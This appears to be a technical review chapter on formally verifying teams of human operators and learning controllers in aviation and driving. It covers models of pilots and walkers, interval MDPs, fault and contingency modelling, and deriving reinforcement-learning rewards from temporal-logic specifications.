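### Task models and cognitive models

A task model sets out the procedure a person should follow, such as a checklist. It can come straight from the manual, but a guarantee based on it covers only people who follow the manual. *Plenty to FRET About* mentions early work that combined models of teamwork with model checking for teams of astronauts and robots.

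Cognitive models derive a response from what a person perceives, remembers and decides. ACT-R, a widely used framework, simulates thought in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, the simulated person takes in information and selects a rule that determines the next mental step or movement. The model needs values for quantities such as memory decay and random variation, preferably from experiments on similar tasks. It can then simulate responses to situations that nobody has recorded.

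An ACT-R driver model is too complex for a model checker to analyse directly, so *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* treats it as a black box. A learning algorithm feeds it sequences of inputs, records the responses and builds a small automaton that reproduces them. Random tests then look for differences between the automaton and the full simulation. The tool UPPAAL TIGA solves a game between the automation and the learned automaton, and any strategy it finds keeps the system safe against everything the learned automaton can do. If no such strategy exists, the designers can refine the driver model or give the automation more actions.

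The guarantee holds for the automaton, which approximates a simulation that in turn approximates a real driver. The proof does not cover rare responses that the random tests miss. Correcting the automaton with counterexamples from the full simulation could add these responses, but nobody has proved that the repeated corrections eventually end, and the published case study did not yet use this method.

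Reinforcement learning can also produce the simulated person. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models a driver who has just taken over as a POMDP with built-in cognitive limits. Training rewards the simulated driver for making progress, staying in the lane and controlling speed, among other things. The simulated driver is then a second trained policy, so a proof about the team has to cover both it and the learned controller.

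### Behaviour learned from recordings

*Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) starts from a model of how people walk that other researchers had learned from experiments in a virtual environment. The walkers had three goals: to follow a path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. The weight of each goal came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

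The checkable version places the walker on a grid, facing one of eight directions and able to move left, straight on or right. For each goal, a learned table gives every move a score that depends on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. The weighted sum of the three scores is the total score qᵢ of move i, and the probability of that move is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/τ).

The temperature, τ, controls how much the walker's behaviour varies. If three moves have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the walker chooses the best one 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 41 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

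Sometimes the data don't determine the scores. If two obstacles are equally close, for example, the model can't identify which one the walker is avoiding. Junges and colleagues left the choice between the two sets of scores open in such cases. The result is an MDP whose open choices all concern the walker.

They checked this MDP before adding a robot. For each property, the tool computed the lowest and highest probability over all ways of settling the open choices, and a wide gap between the two meant that the missing data mattered. The check also exposed faults in the learned behaviour. On a 20 × 20 grid, most simulated walks to the target area took more than 30 steps, because the model rewarded reaching waypoints and did not penalize walking in circles. Walkers also often left the grid, because the tables did not account for its edges.

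The researchers then added a robot that can turn or move forward. In each round the robot moves first, so it can't exploit knowledge of the walker's next step. The result is a stochastic game in which one player controls the robot and the other makes the walker's undetermined choices. The guarantee for a strategy computed from this game holds whatever those choices are, but it still relies on the learned probabilities for everything else.

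To study the trade-off between speed and safety, they settled the open choices with a fixed rule, which turned the game into an MDP. On an 8 × 8 grid, one strategy had a 92 per cent chance of crossing without a collision within 10 steps and a 93 per cent chance within 30. A slower strategy had a 90 per cent chance within 10 steps and a 99 per cent chance within 30.

Games were much harder to solve. The 8 × 8 versions had between 2.5 and 16 million states, and the 11 × 11 versions had at least 74 million. Only one of the two solution methods could output a strategy, and with that method, building the model alone took up to 200 hours for the smaller 11 × 11 game. Junges and colleagues also concluded that a walker without memory, whose variation depends on a single temperature parameter, is a rough approximation of a person and probably does things that the recorded people did not.

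Model size had already limited work on controllers that steer together with a person. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016), the model of an 8 × 8 grid with one obstacle had 2,304 states. Adding a second obstacle raised the number to 82,944, and the computation ran out of memory.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes a later method for a wheelchair and a drone. The method records a person's commands in simulation, infers a strategy from them by inverse reinforcement learning, and changes that strategy until it meets the specification. The controller then supplies commands that produce the corrected strategy when blended with the person's own. The method works only while the person keeps steering as they did in the recordings.

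### People who adapt to the controller

A wheelchair user who notices that the chair corrects bad steering may begin to steer less carefully. Earlier recordings of the user's steering would then no longer be accurate, because the controller has changed the behaviour they describe. Junges and colleagues faced a simple form of this problem, because their walkers had never encountered the robot. They modelled one walker who ignores the robot and another who avoids it like a fixed obstacle. Neither model covers a walker who learns that the robot always gives way and starts to cut in front of it.

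The small copilot example shows how a pilot's adaptation can invalidate a proof. The "always warn" policy keeps the risk of straying at 2.2 per cent if the pilot acts on 90 warnings in 100. Suppose engineers measured this rate with a copilot that seldom gave warnings, and that constant warnings reduce it to 70 in 100. The risk is then 0.06/0.76, or 7.9 per cent, which breaks the 5 per cent limit. The calculation and the measurement were both correct, but the policy changed the pilot's response rate after it was measured.

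One reply is to replace each probability with an interval. The tool then looks for the policy with the best result when every probability takes its worst value within its interval:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over allowed P of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

If the pilot acts on between 70 and 95 of every 100 warnings, the risk under "always warn" lies between 1.0 and 7.9 per cent, and the tool reports that the risk can exceed the limit. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm already include an efficient algorithm for such interval MDPs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to all LTL specifications and gives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

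However, learned intervals account only for the chance that a limited sample misrepresents the pilots it came from, so they shrink as the sample grows. A million flights with the old copilot would give a very narrow interval around 0.9, which would not cover a fall to 0.7 with the new controller. To cover adaptation, the interval has to be wide enough to include behaviour that the new controller may cause, and choosing that width takes judgement or trials with the controller itself.

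Feng and colleagues proposed a more flexible model of the drone's operator. At each checkpoint, the model allows a set of probability distributions, called the admissible operating region. If the region contains a single distribution, the
result is the fixed-probability model, and if it contains every distribution, the operator is completely free. Designers can start with a large region, find the corner that harms the mission most, and study whether real operators ever behave that way. This focuses data collection on the assumptions that most affect the result.

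Worst-case models still cover a pilot who adapts, as long as the pilot's actions are among those they list. But they treat the person as an opponent, and adaptation often helps the team, as when a pilot learns which warnings to trust. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) offers a middle way. It uses games in which both players move at the same time, probabilities can be given as intervals, and each player can have separate goals. With separate goals, the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This is a strong assumption for a human partner, because a tired pilot may not play the equilibrium strategy.

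The last reply is to keep measuring after deployment. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to do this for a mobile robot. When the robot's neural network changes, the system measures the errors again and computes a new controller during operation. If the method were applied to a person, it would always lag behind their behaviour, because it needs enough new responses to detect a change. The new controller could also change that behaviour again. If the copilot reduced its warnings because pilots had begun to ignore them, pilots might start to respond more often, and the latest estimate would also be out of date.

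Operators can also use measurement more modestly, to decide when to withdraw a controller rather than to change it. In the copilot example, the 5 per cent limit holds as long as the pilot acts on at least about 79 warnings in 100. An operator that tracks this rate across its fleet can withdraw the copilot for review when the rate falls towards that level, even if nobody yet knows why pilots have changed.

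## Modelling contingencies

To check a team of pilot and copilot, engineers have to model the events that lead to warnings and the ways a person or component can fail to respond. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) distinguish contingencies that begin inside an uncrewed aircraft, such as an engine failure or a lost link, from those that begin outside it, such as a collision threat.

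The right response depends on the mission as well as the event. A drone delivering parts to an offshore wind farm can, as a last resort, crash into the sea on purpose, but one carrying aid to a flooded region cannot, because nobody knows where a crash would be safe and later deliveries may need the aircraft. A model has to include enough of the surroundings to distinguish these cases.

### Abnormal events as transitions

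The simplest way to model a contingency is to add a transition. The small copilot model starts in *bad*, with the aircraft already navigating by an unreliable sensor. A fuller version would start in a new state, *normal*, and include a transition to *bad*. If engineers don't specify when the fault occurs, the checker covers a fault at every possible moment. If they know how often the sensor fails, they can give the transition a probability, or an interval of probabilities if they know the rate only roughly.

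Probabilities can hide a bad response, however. Suppose that GPS becomes unreliable at most once per flight, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. Under the policy "always silent", the aircraft strays on about 32 per cent of the flights with a fault, or between 0.3 and 3.2 per cent of all flights. The policy broke the 5 per cent limit before, and now it meets the limit only because faults are rare. To prevent this, the requirement has to apply from the moment of the fault:

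P≥1 [□(*bad* ⟹ P≤0.05 [◇ *lost*])]

"Always silent" breaks this version however rare the fault is, as long as it can happen at all.

Some events matter only once they have lasted for a certain time. One of the spacecraft requirements that Ma and colleagues translated concerns the loss of the signal from BeiDou, China's navigation satellites. If the signal has been missing for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the computer must switch immediately to the star tracker. A model of this needs a timer, t, that restarts whenever the signal returns:

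□((*inertial mode* ∧ t > 12.8 s) ⟹ ○ *star tracker*)

A signal that drops out for 12 seconds, returns briefly and drops out again never triggers the switch.

A fault can also end before anything reacts to it. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked the copilot without a model of the aircraft's behaviour, in one counterexample the sensors went wrong and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed them. Excluding such runs is reasonable only if real sensors don't behave that way, but GPS reception between tall buildings may well drop out and return.

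### A pilot who never answers

A faulty component can keep producing wrong outputs, so engineers often model the fault as a change in the component itself. *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes AMASE, a tool that adds faults to models written in AADL and AGREE. The engineer defines how a fault changes a component's output, and the tool substitutes the faulty output whenever the fault is active.

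The main example is the wheel brakes of an aircraft. A sensor reports whether the pilot is pressing the brake pedal, and a fault with a probability of five in a million inverts that report. The other components react to the wrong value as their contracts prescribe, and the model checker determines whether a safety requirement fails, so the engineer doesn't have to trace the consequences by hand.

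AMASE can also model a fault that sends different values to different receivers. For example, a broken GPS unit might send the correct position to the copilot and a wrong one to the pilot's display. The copilot's warning would then be correct, but the pilot would have good reason to reject it.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the unresponsive pilot to future work, and Ganeriwala and colleagues later used AMASE to model one as a fault. The fault replaces the pilot's answer to a warning with "neutral", which is neither agreement nor disagreement. Two team requirements fail when the fault is active. One requires the pilot to respond to warnings, so it fails trivially. Ganeriwala and colleagues advise reconsidering this requirement if designers no longer assume that the pilot will answer.

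The other is the team's main safety property, which allows an unreliable sensor to be active only in three exceptional cases. AMASE returned this two-step counterexample:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | GPS | GPS |
| GPS reliable? | no | no |
| GPS error | level 1 | level 2 |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | GPS | lidar |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier? | yes | yes |
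| Pilot's response | neutral | neutral |
| Safety property | holds | fails |

At step 0, GPS has only just become unreliable, so the property holds. The copilot recommends lidar, and the pilot's answer is not due until step 1. At step 1, the fault suppresses that answer. The copilot may change sensors only if the pilot agrees, so GPS stays active. None of the three exceptions applies, because the pilot has not disagreed, GPS was already unreliable at step 0, and a reliable sensor was available then.

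The copilot has satisfied its contract throughout. The counterexample shows a case for which the design has no rule, but it does not show how often pilots stay silent or whether a second step on GPS would endanger the aircraft.

### The five-second switch

The learning copilot's five-second rule covers a pilot who doesn't answer, but only if the error is "within a safety threshold". Ganeriwala and colleagues use almost the same phrase for the severe errors that always trigger a warning, so the rule seems to apply only to those. Both errors in the counterexample are in the intermediate ranges, where the copilot learns whether to warn. On this reading, the copilot would still leave GPS active in the case that AMASE found. If the phrase instead means errors below some limit, the rule covers the counterexample but not the most severe errors.

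Ganeriwala and colleagues demonstrated the switch in a flight simulator, in trials without pilot input, but report no proof of it. Davis writes that the project used AMASE to analyse delayed responses and proved each requirement for a copilot with learning, but does not mention the switch. The 2021 project included a check with a five-step limit for changing to lidar, but only for the earlier copilot, which needed the pilot's agreement.

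To prove the rule correct, engineers would first have to change the contract, which currently allows the active sensor to change only if the pilot agrees. The safety property would also need a fourth exception, because an unreliable sensor could stay active while the copilot waits for an answer. The pilot might also disagree after six seconds, when the copilot has already switched sensors. If the pilot has final authority, the copilot should presumably switch back, but a designer has to decide this and write it down.

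The choice of replacement sensor also matters more when the copilot switches without asking the pilot. In 2021, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that their copilot recommended a new sensor without first checking that it was reliable. A pilot might have caught that mistake before agreeing to the switch.

### Losing the link to the ground

An uncrewed aircraft can lose contact with its human operator if the radio link fails. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues studied a remotely operated cargo aircraft whose software has to choose what to do in that case. The software has four procedures, including normal flight. The researchers' sources included interviews with drone pilots and a flight manual for the MQ-9, a large military drone.

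| Procedure | Situation | Waiting time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Link working | none | Continue as planned |
| C2 | Link lost over a populous or lightly populated area | 1 minute | Return to base |
| C3 | Link lost over a lightly populated area | 8 minutes | Return to base |
| C4 | Link lost over an unpopulated area | 1 minute | Keep course at a lower altitude |

C2 and C3 overlap over lightly populated areas, and this is where the software can learn. The software consists of if-then rules in Soar, a framework that the copilot also uses. When the rules propose several actions and nothing favours one of them, Soar works out a preference and stores it as a new rule. Over repeated flight trials, the software added timers of two and four minutes. It came to prefer the shorter ones, which made it check more often what lay below, because its forecasts of when it would reach a populated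 area were uncertain. The learning had to respect the concern that the aircraft should not fly over a populated area for more than a minute without a link.

A translator then turned the rules into timed automata for the model checker Uppaal. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. In a simple version of the lost-link case, a clock starts from zero when the link fails, and the aircraft enters a waiting state. If the link returns before the clock reaches its limit, the aircraft goes back to normal flight. Otherwise, it carries out the procedure. The clock can take any value up to its limit, so the checker covers a link that returns after 3 seconds or 59.9 seconds without a separate entry for each.

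Neogi and colleagues verified six requirements. One is that losing the link starts a timer, which runs until the link returns. Three determine which procedure starts over which kind of area. Another is that the software commands the aircraft to turn back in an emergency, for example when the one-minute timer runs out over a populated area. The last is that learned rules resolve ties between proposed actions. Uppaal checked the two parts of this last requirement in about 1 and 21 seconds on a laptop. The learned rules could be translated for Uppaal because Soar writes them in the same form as hand-written ones, whereas a neural network has no such list of rules.

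These requirements do not cover the one-minute limit itself. An aircraft that waits for a minute over the middle of a city and then turns round will be over the city for longer than a minute, even if the software sends every command on time. Proving that the aircraft meets the limit would require adding its speed, its turning circle and a population map to the model.

### One query for a family of situations

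An obstacle can stand in so many places that engineers cannot enter each one as a separate event. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, leave the positions and sizes of obstacles and no-fly zones as unknowns. They then ask whether any allowed arrangement defeats a given drone mission. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, looks for a solution to

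∃θ ∃X₀, …, X_K : Run(X₀, …, X_K, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X₀, …, X_K, θ).

θ is the arrangement, and X₀ to X_K are the drone's successive states, each with a position, a battery level and a flight mode. Run means that the drone follows its policy in that arrangement. Φ is the requirement that the drone lands at its destination within K steps, never enters the failure state and obeys every safety rule on the way. A solution is a counterexample, which gives an arrangement and a flight in it that violates Φ. If no solution exists, the mission succeeds in every allowed arrangement.

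Simulation can check only a small fraction of the possible arrangements of obstacles and no-fly zones. In the ranges that Ul Ain and colleagues give for low-risk areas, one obstacle has about 26,000 combinations of position and size, and one no-fly zone has about 8,600, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to place two of each. Simulating them all at a million per second would take about 1,600 years.

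On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, the researchers ran 3,643 queries with obstacles and zones away from the drone's usual path, and the solver proved that none had a counterexample. They ran another 3,526 queries with obstacles and zones on or near the path, and the solver found a counterexample for each. No query took more than ten seconds.

Some of these answers are easy to see without a solver. In one safe case, the drone never goes beyond y = 28 and every obstacle and zone begins at y = 38 or higher, so the drone cannot reach them. In one unsafe case, the solver placed a no-fly zone across the start of the route. The method would be most useful where an engineer can't see the answer from a drawing.

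The guarantee also holds only for the grid model, in which obstacles and no-fly zones stay still. The model checks the drone's position only at grid points, so it could miss a diagonal move that clips an obstacle's corner. A counterexample shows that some arrangement makes the mission fail, but not how likely that arrangement is. The policy is a few hand-written rules, such as climbing when an obstacle is ahead. With a learned policy, the query would also have to include the network's calculations.

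### Combined and cascading contingencies

The wheel-brake model of Stewart and colleagues contains 141 possible faults. Ignoring the order in which the faults occur, they form 9,870 pairs, 457,310 sets of three and nearly 16 million sets of four. Each fault added to the model doubles the total number of combinations, which for 141 faults is about 3 × 10⁴².

Engineers can limit AMASE's search by setting a maximum number of simultaneous faults or by ignoring combinations whose probability falls below a threshold. The tool can then list the minimal combinations that break a requirement, meaning those with no smaller part that also breaks it. *Fault-Aware Modeling and Specification for Efficient Formal Safety Analysis*, by Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues, also uses model checking to find dangerous combinations. xSAP, a tool from the Italian research institute FBK, extends a normal model with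 faults and their common causes.

A probability threshold can mislead when failures share a cause. Suppose that an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and that each fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one flight in 10 billion, so an analysis that ignores events rarer than one in a billion flights would leave out the double failure. But if the pumps share a compartment, and an explosion there disables both on one flight in 10 million, the double failure is about a thousand times as likely.

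Stewart and colleagues use two pumps in one compartment to show how an engineer can model one fault triggering others. AMASE counts an explosion that disables both pumps as a single fault, so even an analysis limited to one fault at a time includes it. The engineer has to enter the link between the faults by hand because the pumps exchange no data that the model checker could trace.

A person can also link failures. Nagarajan and colleagues expect that, for economic reasons, one remote pilot will often be responsible for several drones. Suppose that the proof for each drone assumes the pilot will decide within 15 seconds, and that each decision takes 10. Each proof is correct for a drone with its own pilot. But if a storm makes four drones need a decision at the same time, a shared pilot who handles them one by one responds after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, so the assumption fails for three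 of them.

Outside events can also interact. In one mission that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, an accident on a motorway brings in rescue helicopters, which block a cargo drone's route, while bad weather may make it unsafe to continue. The drone can return to its base or divert to another airport. If its rule for a blocked route is to divert, and the storm lies between the drone and the other airport, the rule sends the drone into the storm. Checking the rule against a model that allows only one contingency at a time would not reveal this problem.

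### How engineers build the list

In civil aviation, the list of contingencies comes largely from hazard analysis. In the standard process that Stewart and colleagues describe, engineers identify how each function of a system could fail and classify the resulting hazards. They then work backwards from an undesired event to its possible causes, which they arrange in a fault tree.

One function of the copilot is to warn about an unreliable sensor. It can fail by giving no warning, warning too late, or warning about a fault that doesn't exist. An analyst can find further causes by working backwards from "the aircraft keeps using an unreliable sensor". The pilot may miss the warning or wrongly reject it, or the other sensors may have failed as well. The list of contingencies now includes the silent pilot, whom the first copilot model had excluded by assumption.

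Stewart and colleagues observe that safety analysts often lack detailed knowledge of the software, so their investigation typically stops at the system level. Sharing a model with the software's designers helps, because a checker can then follow a fault through the software's contracts. But the checker can combine only the faults that somebody has entered.

Accident reports are one source of contingencies, but Neogi and colleagues also wanted to learn from flights that people kept safe. They took 29 reports about arrivals at Charlotte airport in North Carolina from a NASA database and found 99 statements about how pilots and controllers had anticipated, noticed or handled a disturbance. They grouped these statements into 19 strategies. The sample is small and covers only one airport, but such reports can include contingencies that accident investigators never examined because crews managed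 them well.

Some situations are hard to list in advance, however many records an engineer has. For example, highway patrol cars may slow all the traffic on a freeway because of a construction closure ahead. A driverless car that comes up behind them should stay there even if it has room to pass.

Most lists of contingencies would include roadworks and police cars, but patrol cars that deliberately hold traffic back would be easier to forget. In a model where every slow vehicle is something to overtake, passing these patrol cars would count as correct behaviour.

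Long experience does not guarantee a complete list either. A fleet can have a good average record and still mishandle an unusual situation.

Engineers can depend less on a list of foreseen contingencies if they describe contingencies by their effects. Instead of separate entries for roadworks, floods and police operations, a model of an automated car can include the event "the road ahead becomes unavailable" and let it happen at any place and time that leaves the car room to stop. A proof that the car then stops safely also covers causes that nobody thought of, but it still assumes that the car recognizes that the road is unavailable.

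## Training the controller from a formal specification and from the human partner

Once engineers have a specification and a model of the pilot and the contingencies, they need a reward that makes training produce the behaviour they want. In the small copilot example, poorly chosen penalties made silence the best policy. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of Pac-Man in which the player gains 100 points for collecting the food and otherwise loses 1 point per step. The safety requirement is to avoid the ghost, but the reward has no term for the ghost. Designers can instead derive the reward from the specification, or let the human partner supply it, which is how the copilot learns when to warn.

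### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose that the controller of an air taxi has to answer an alert from the pilot, then land, and never enter a closed zone. In LTL this is:

◇(*answer* ∧ ○◇ *land*) ∧ □¬*zone*

A learning algorithm works one step at a time, so it needs a record of how much of the formula the flight has already fulfilled. An automaton with four states can keep this record. At each step it reads which of the labels *answer*, *land* and *zone* are true, and moves accordingly:

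| Current state | If *answer* | If *land* | If *zone* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (alert not answered) | go to Answered | stay | go to Failure |
| Answered (not yet landed) | stay | go to Success | go to Failure |
| Success | final | final | final |
| Failure | final | final | final |

If no label is true, the automaton stays in its current state. If *zone* is true at the same time as another label, *zone* takes precedence. Success can be final only because the flight ends with the landing. Otherwise the aircraft could later enter the zone and violate the formula.

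Writing the table also exposes a gap in the requirement. An aircraft that lands before answering stays in Waiting, because the formula allows an early landing and only requires another after the answer. To forbid early landings, engineers must add that restriction to the formula, which changes the table entry from "stay" to "go to Failure".

The best action depends on the automaton's state as well as the aircraft's. Above the landing pad, the controller should land if it has answered the alert and answer first if it hasn't. Training therefore uses pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. These pairs form a new MDP, the product MDP, with the transition probabilities

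P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

L(s′) is the set of labels that are true in s′, and δ is the automaton's table. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives a slightly more general form of this definition. The aircraft moves as it did before, and the automaton updates its state from the labels. With 10,000 environment states, the product has up to 40,000 states. As *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) points out, software doesn't have to build them all in advance, because it can update q after each step.

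Some requirements are never finished, such as "report your position again and again", written □◇*report*. The automaton for such a requirement has accepting states, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits them infinitely often. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) formulates training as maximizing the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

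### Rewarding progress

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward on each transition. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a version with one accepting and one rejecting state, which fits the air taxi. The simplest choice is to give 1 point for reaching Success and nothing otherwise. An untrained policy that acts almost at random may fly thousands of times before it answers, avoids the zone and lands, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. Giving 0.2 for the move to Answered and 0.8 for the landing lets it start learning earlier.

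The automaton also prevents the controller from exploiting the reward. If the controller received 0.2 points for every answer, it could keep answering and never land. The reward machine gives these points only for the move from Waiting to Answered, which can happen only once per flight.

Using the reward machine also lets the algorithm learn more from each step. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the total reward, Q(s, a), expected after taking action a in state s. The version in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a separate set of estimates for each state of the reward machine and updates every set after each step. If a gust pushes the aircraft into the zone while the machine is in Waiting, the algorithm also learns that the same move would have been a mistake in Answered.

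However, the policy with the highest reward isn't always the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the aircraft has answered and landing earns a reward of 1. A short route takes 10 steps, with a 5 per cent chance that a gust pushes the aircraft into the closed zone. A long route takes 30 steps and carries no risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected reward is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.86, for the short route and 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, for the long one, so training favours the short route. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 0.94 and 0.97, so it favours the long route. A penalty for entering the zone would also help, but the right penalty or discount factor depends on how likely the gust is, which the designers may not know.

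A wrong label can also make the reward wrong. If a faulty detector reports an answer that the controller never gave, the machine rewards the wrong behaviour.

Some methods train without the automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes a system that learns its own estimate of progress. The system outperformed methods that use the automaton, and it learned a requirement that no finite automaton can express, a run of one symbol followed by an equally long run of another. Engineers would still need the original formula to check the result, because the learned estimate can be wrong.

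### What convergence results promise

Q-learning with one table entry for each state and action converges to an optimal policy in the limit. The proof assumes that training tries every action in every state infinitely often, that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and that the update size shrinks at a suitable rate. In the original MDP, a reward for "landing after answering" violates the assumption about rewards because it depends on the past. In the product MDP, the automaton's state records that past, so the assumption holds. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses this to show that any algorithm guaranteed to find optimal policies for ordinary MDPs also finds them for reward machines.

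"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an air taxi would still take the risky short route even if its training had converged perfectly.

Convergence in the limit also doesn't bound the number of training steps needed. A stronger result, called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, would give a number of steps after which the policy is, with high probability, close to the best one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) cites two 2022 papers showing that no such guarantee is possible for LTL in general.

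Suppose, for example, that the aircraft must circle forever without entering the closed zone, and that it can choose between two holding patterns. One is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of drifting into the zone at each step. Over an endless flight, the second pattern is certain to fail, but a million training steps will almost surely show no difference between the two. More training doesn't solve the problem, because the chance could always be smaller. For a flight of at most 1,000 steps, the second pattern has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so choosing it adds little risk. A deadline therefore makes the requirement easier to learn as well as more precise.

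*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* found only one earlier method, published in 2024, that converges even in the limit for LTL without deadlines. The paper adds its own algorithm for reaching a goal, which also yields one for LTL. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, recommends a different logic that gives later events less weight, keeps much of LTL's expressive power, and allows PAC guarantees. But under such a logic, entering the closed zone late in a flight is a smaller failure than entering it early, which is hard to justify for a safety requirement.

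These results rarely carry over to deep networks. If a controller observes six quantities and a table divides each into 100 values, the table has 10¹² states. A simulator running 1,000 steps per second would need about 32 years to visit each state once, and the proof requires infinitely many visits to each. A neural network avoids the table by generalizing from the states it has seen to similar ones. But it uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves the action in one state can worsen it in another. Delgrange writes that the learning guarantees no longer hold once a neural network replaces the table. Training a network on a reward machine therefore produces a candidate policy, which engineers have to check separately.

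### Limiting an average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the designers want from what they want to limit. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and training looks for a policy that solves

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all possible runs and d is the limit. In the small copilot example, the designers deducted 1 point for each warning and 3 for straying, and "always silent" came out best. Suppose that they keep these rewards, with γ close to 1, and add a cost of 1 for straying and a limit of 0.05. The expected cost is the probability of straying, so "always silent", at 32 per cent, is no longer allowed.

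One optimal policy under this limit is to toss a weighted coin before each flight, so that the copilot always warns on 90.5 per cent of flights and never warns on the other 9.5 per cent. The average risk of straying from the route is exactly 5 per cent, but on flights without warnings it is about one in three, and nothing about those flights justifies the higher risk. A PCTL requirement that limits the risk from every state would reject this policy if the model records the result of the coin toss.

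Many training methods enforce the limit with a penalty λ. They maximize the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the copilot example, the best policy switches from "always silent" to "always warn" as λ rises past 0.67, the value at which the two policies tie. Training can swing between them, so the final policy may break the limit even if the average over training met it.

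A limit on the average also limits how often extreme values can occur. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most d, it can reach c or more on at most a fraction d/c of flights. For example, if aircraft spend an average of at most 1 second per flight in the closed zone, at most 5 per cent of flights can spend 20 seconds or more there. Only a limit of zero rules out violations altogether, and training flights cannot confirm that a policy meets it, because a rare violation may not occur in any of them.

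Beirami and Islam's experiment with the simulated F-16 used ordinary reinforcement learning without a cost limit, but it still shows how misleading an average can be. The reward penalized airspeed errors and abrupt throttle changes, and added a bonus when the airspeed was within 5 per cent of the target. The researchers trained the policy once, under normal conditions, then tested it in four increasingly difficult scenarios. In the hardest one, the aircraft responded differently from the training model, the throttle had a lower maximum, the measurements were noisy and the commands took effect late. The target speed also jumped during the run, and the airspeed had to stay within 2 per cent of it for the last 5 seconds.

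Beirami and Islam made 20 runs with the policy alone and 20 with each of two shields, components that can change the policy's commands during operation:

| Controller in the hardest scenario | Runs that met the requirement | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |
| Policy with a limit on throttle changes | 15 of 20 | 0.017 |
| Policy with a shield that predicts airspeed | 19 of 20 | 0.017 |

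A positive margin means that a run met the requirement. All three averages are positive, so even the policy that failed in 8 of 20 runs would pass a rule requiring a positive average. The two shields have the same average margin, but one failed five times and the other once. Twenty runs are too few to be confident that the second shield is better, but they do show that the number of failures can't be inferred from the average.

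### How the copilot learns when to warn

The copilot runs on Soar, the rule-based framework that also ran the cargo aircraft's lost-link software. Nason and Laird added reinforcement learning to Soar in *Soar-RL*. A rule can attach a number to an action, and the numbers for each action add up to its score, Q. Soar then chooses an action at random, with probabilities given by the same exponential formula with a temperature as in the model of walking people.

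After each choice, Soar changes the score. The manual chapter Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the change as

ΔQ = α[r + γQ′ − Q],

where r is the reward, Q′ is the score of the next action and α is the learning rate. The default values are α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. If each decision to warn is a separate trial, Q′ drops out. A warning that starts with a score of 0 and always earns +1 then reaches 0.3 after one reward, 0.51 after two and 0.96 after nine. One detail can distort this. Soar counts a reward again in every decision cycle until a rule removes it from memory, so a single click by the pilot could count several times.

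The copilot's behaviour is fixed in the normal and safety-critical error ranges. Ganeriwala and colleagues defined two levels between these ranges. At each level, the copilot learns separately whether to warn about GPS, lidar or the inertial unit, which makes six choices, each with a score for warning and a score for silence.

Training used a scripted pilot instead of a real one. In each learning trial, the simulation introduced a random sensor error and the copilot decided whether to warn. It received +1 if the decision matched the scripted pilot's preference and −1 if it didn't. The scripted pilot was set to prefer a warning whenever the error value was 9 or more, which is where the second level begins. In the test trials, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety-critical range.

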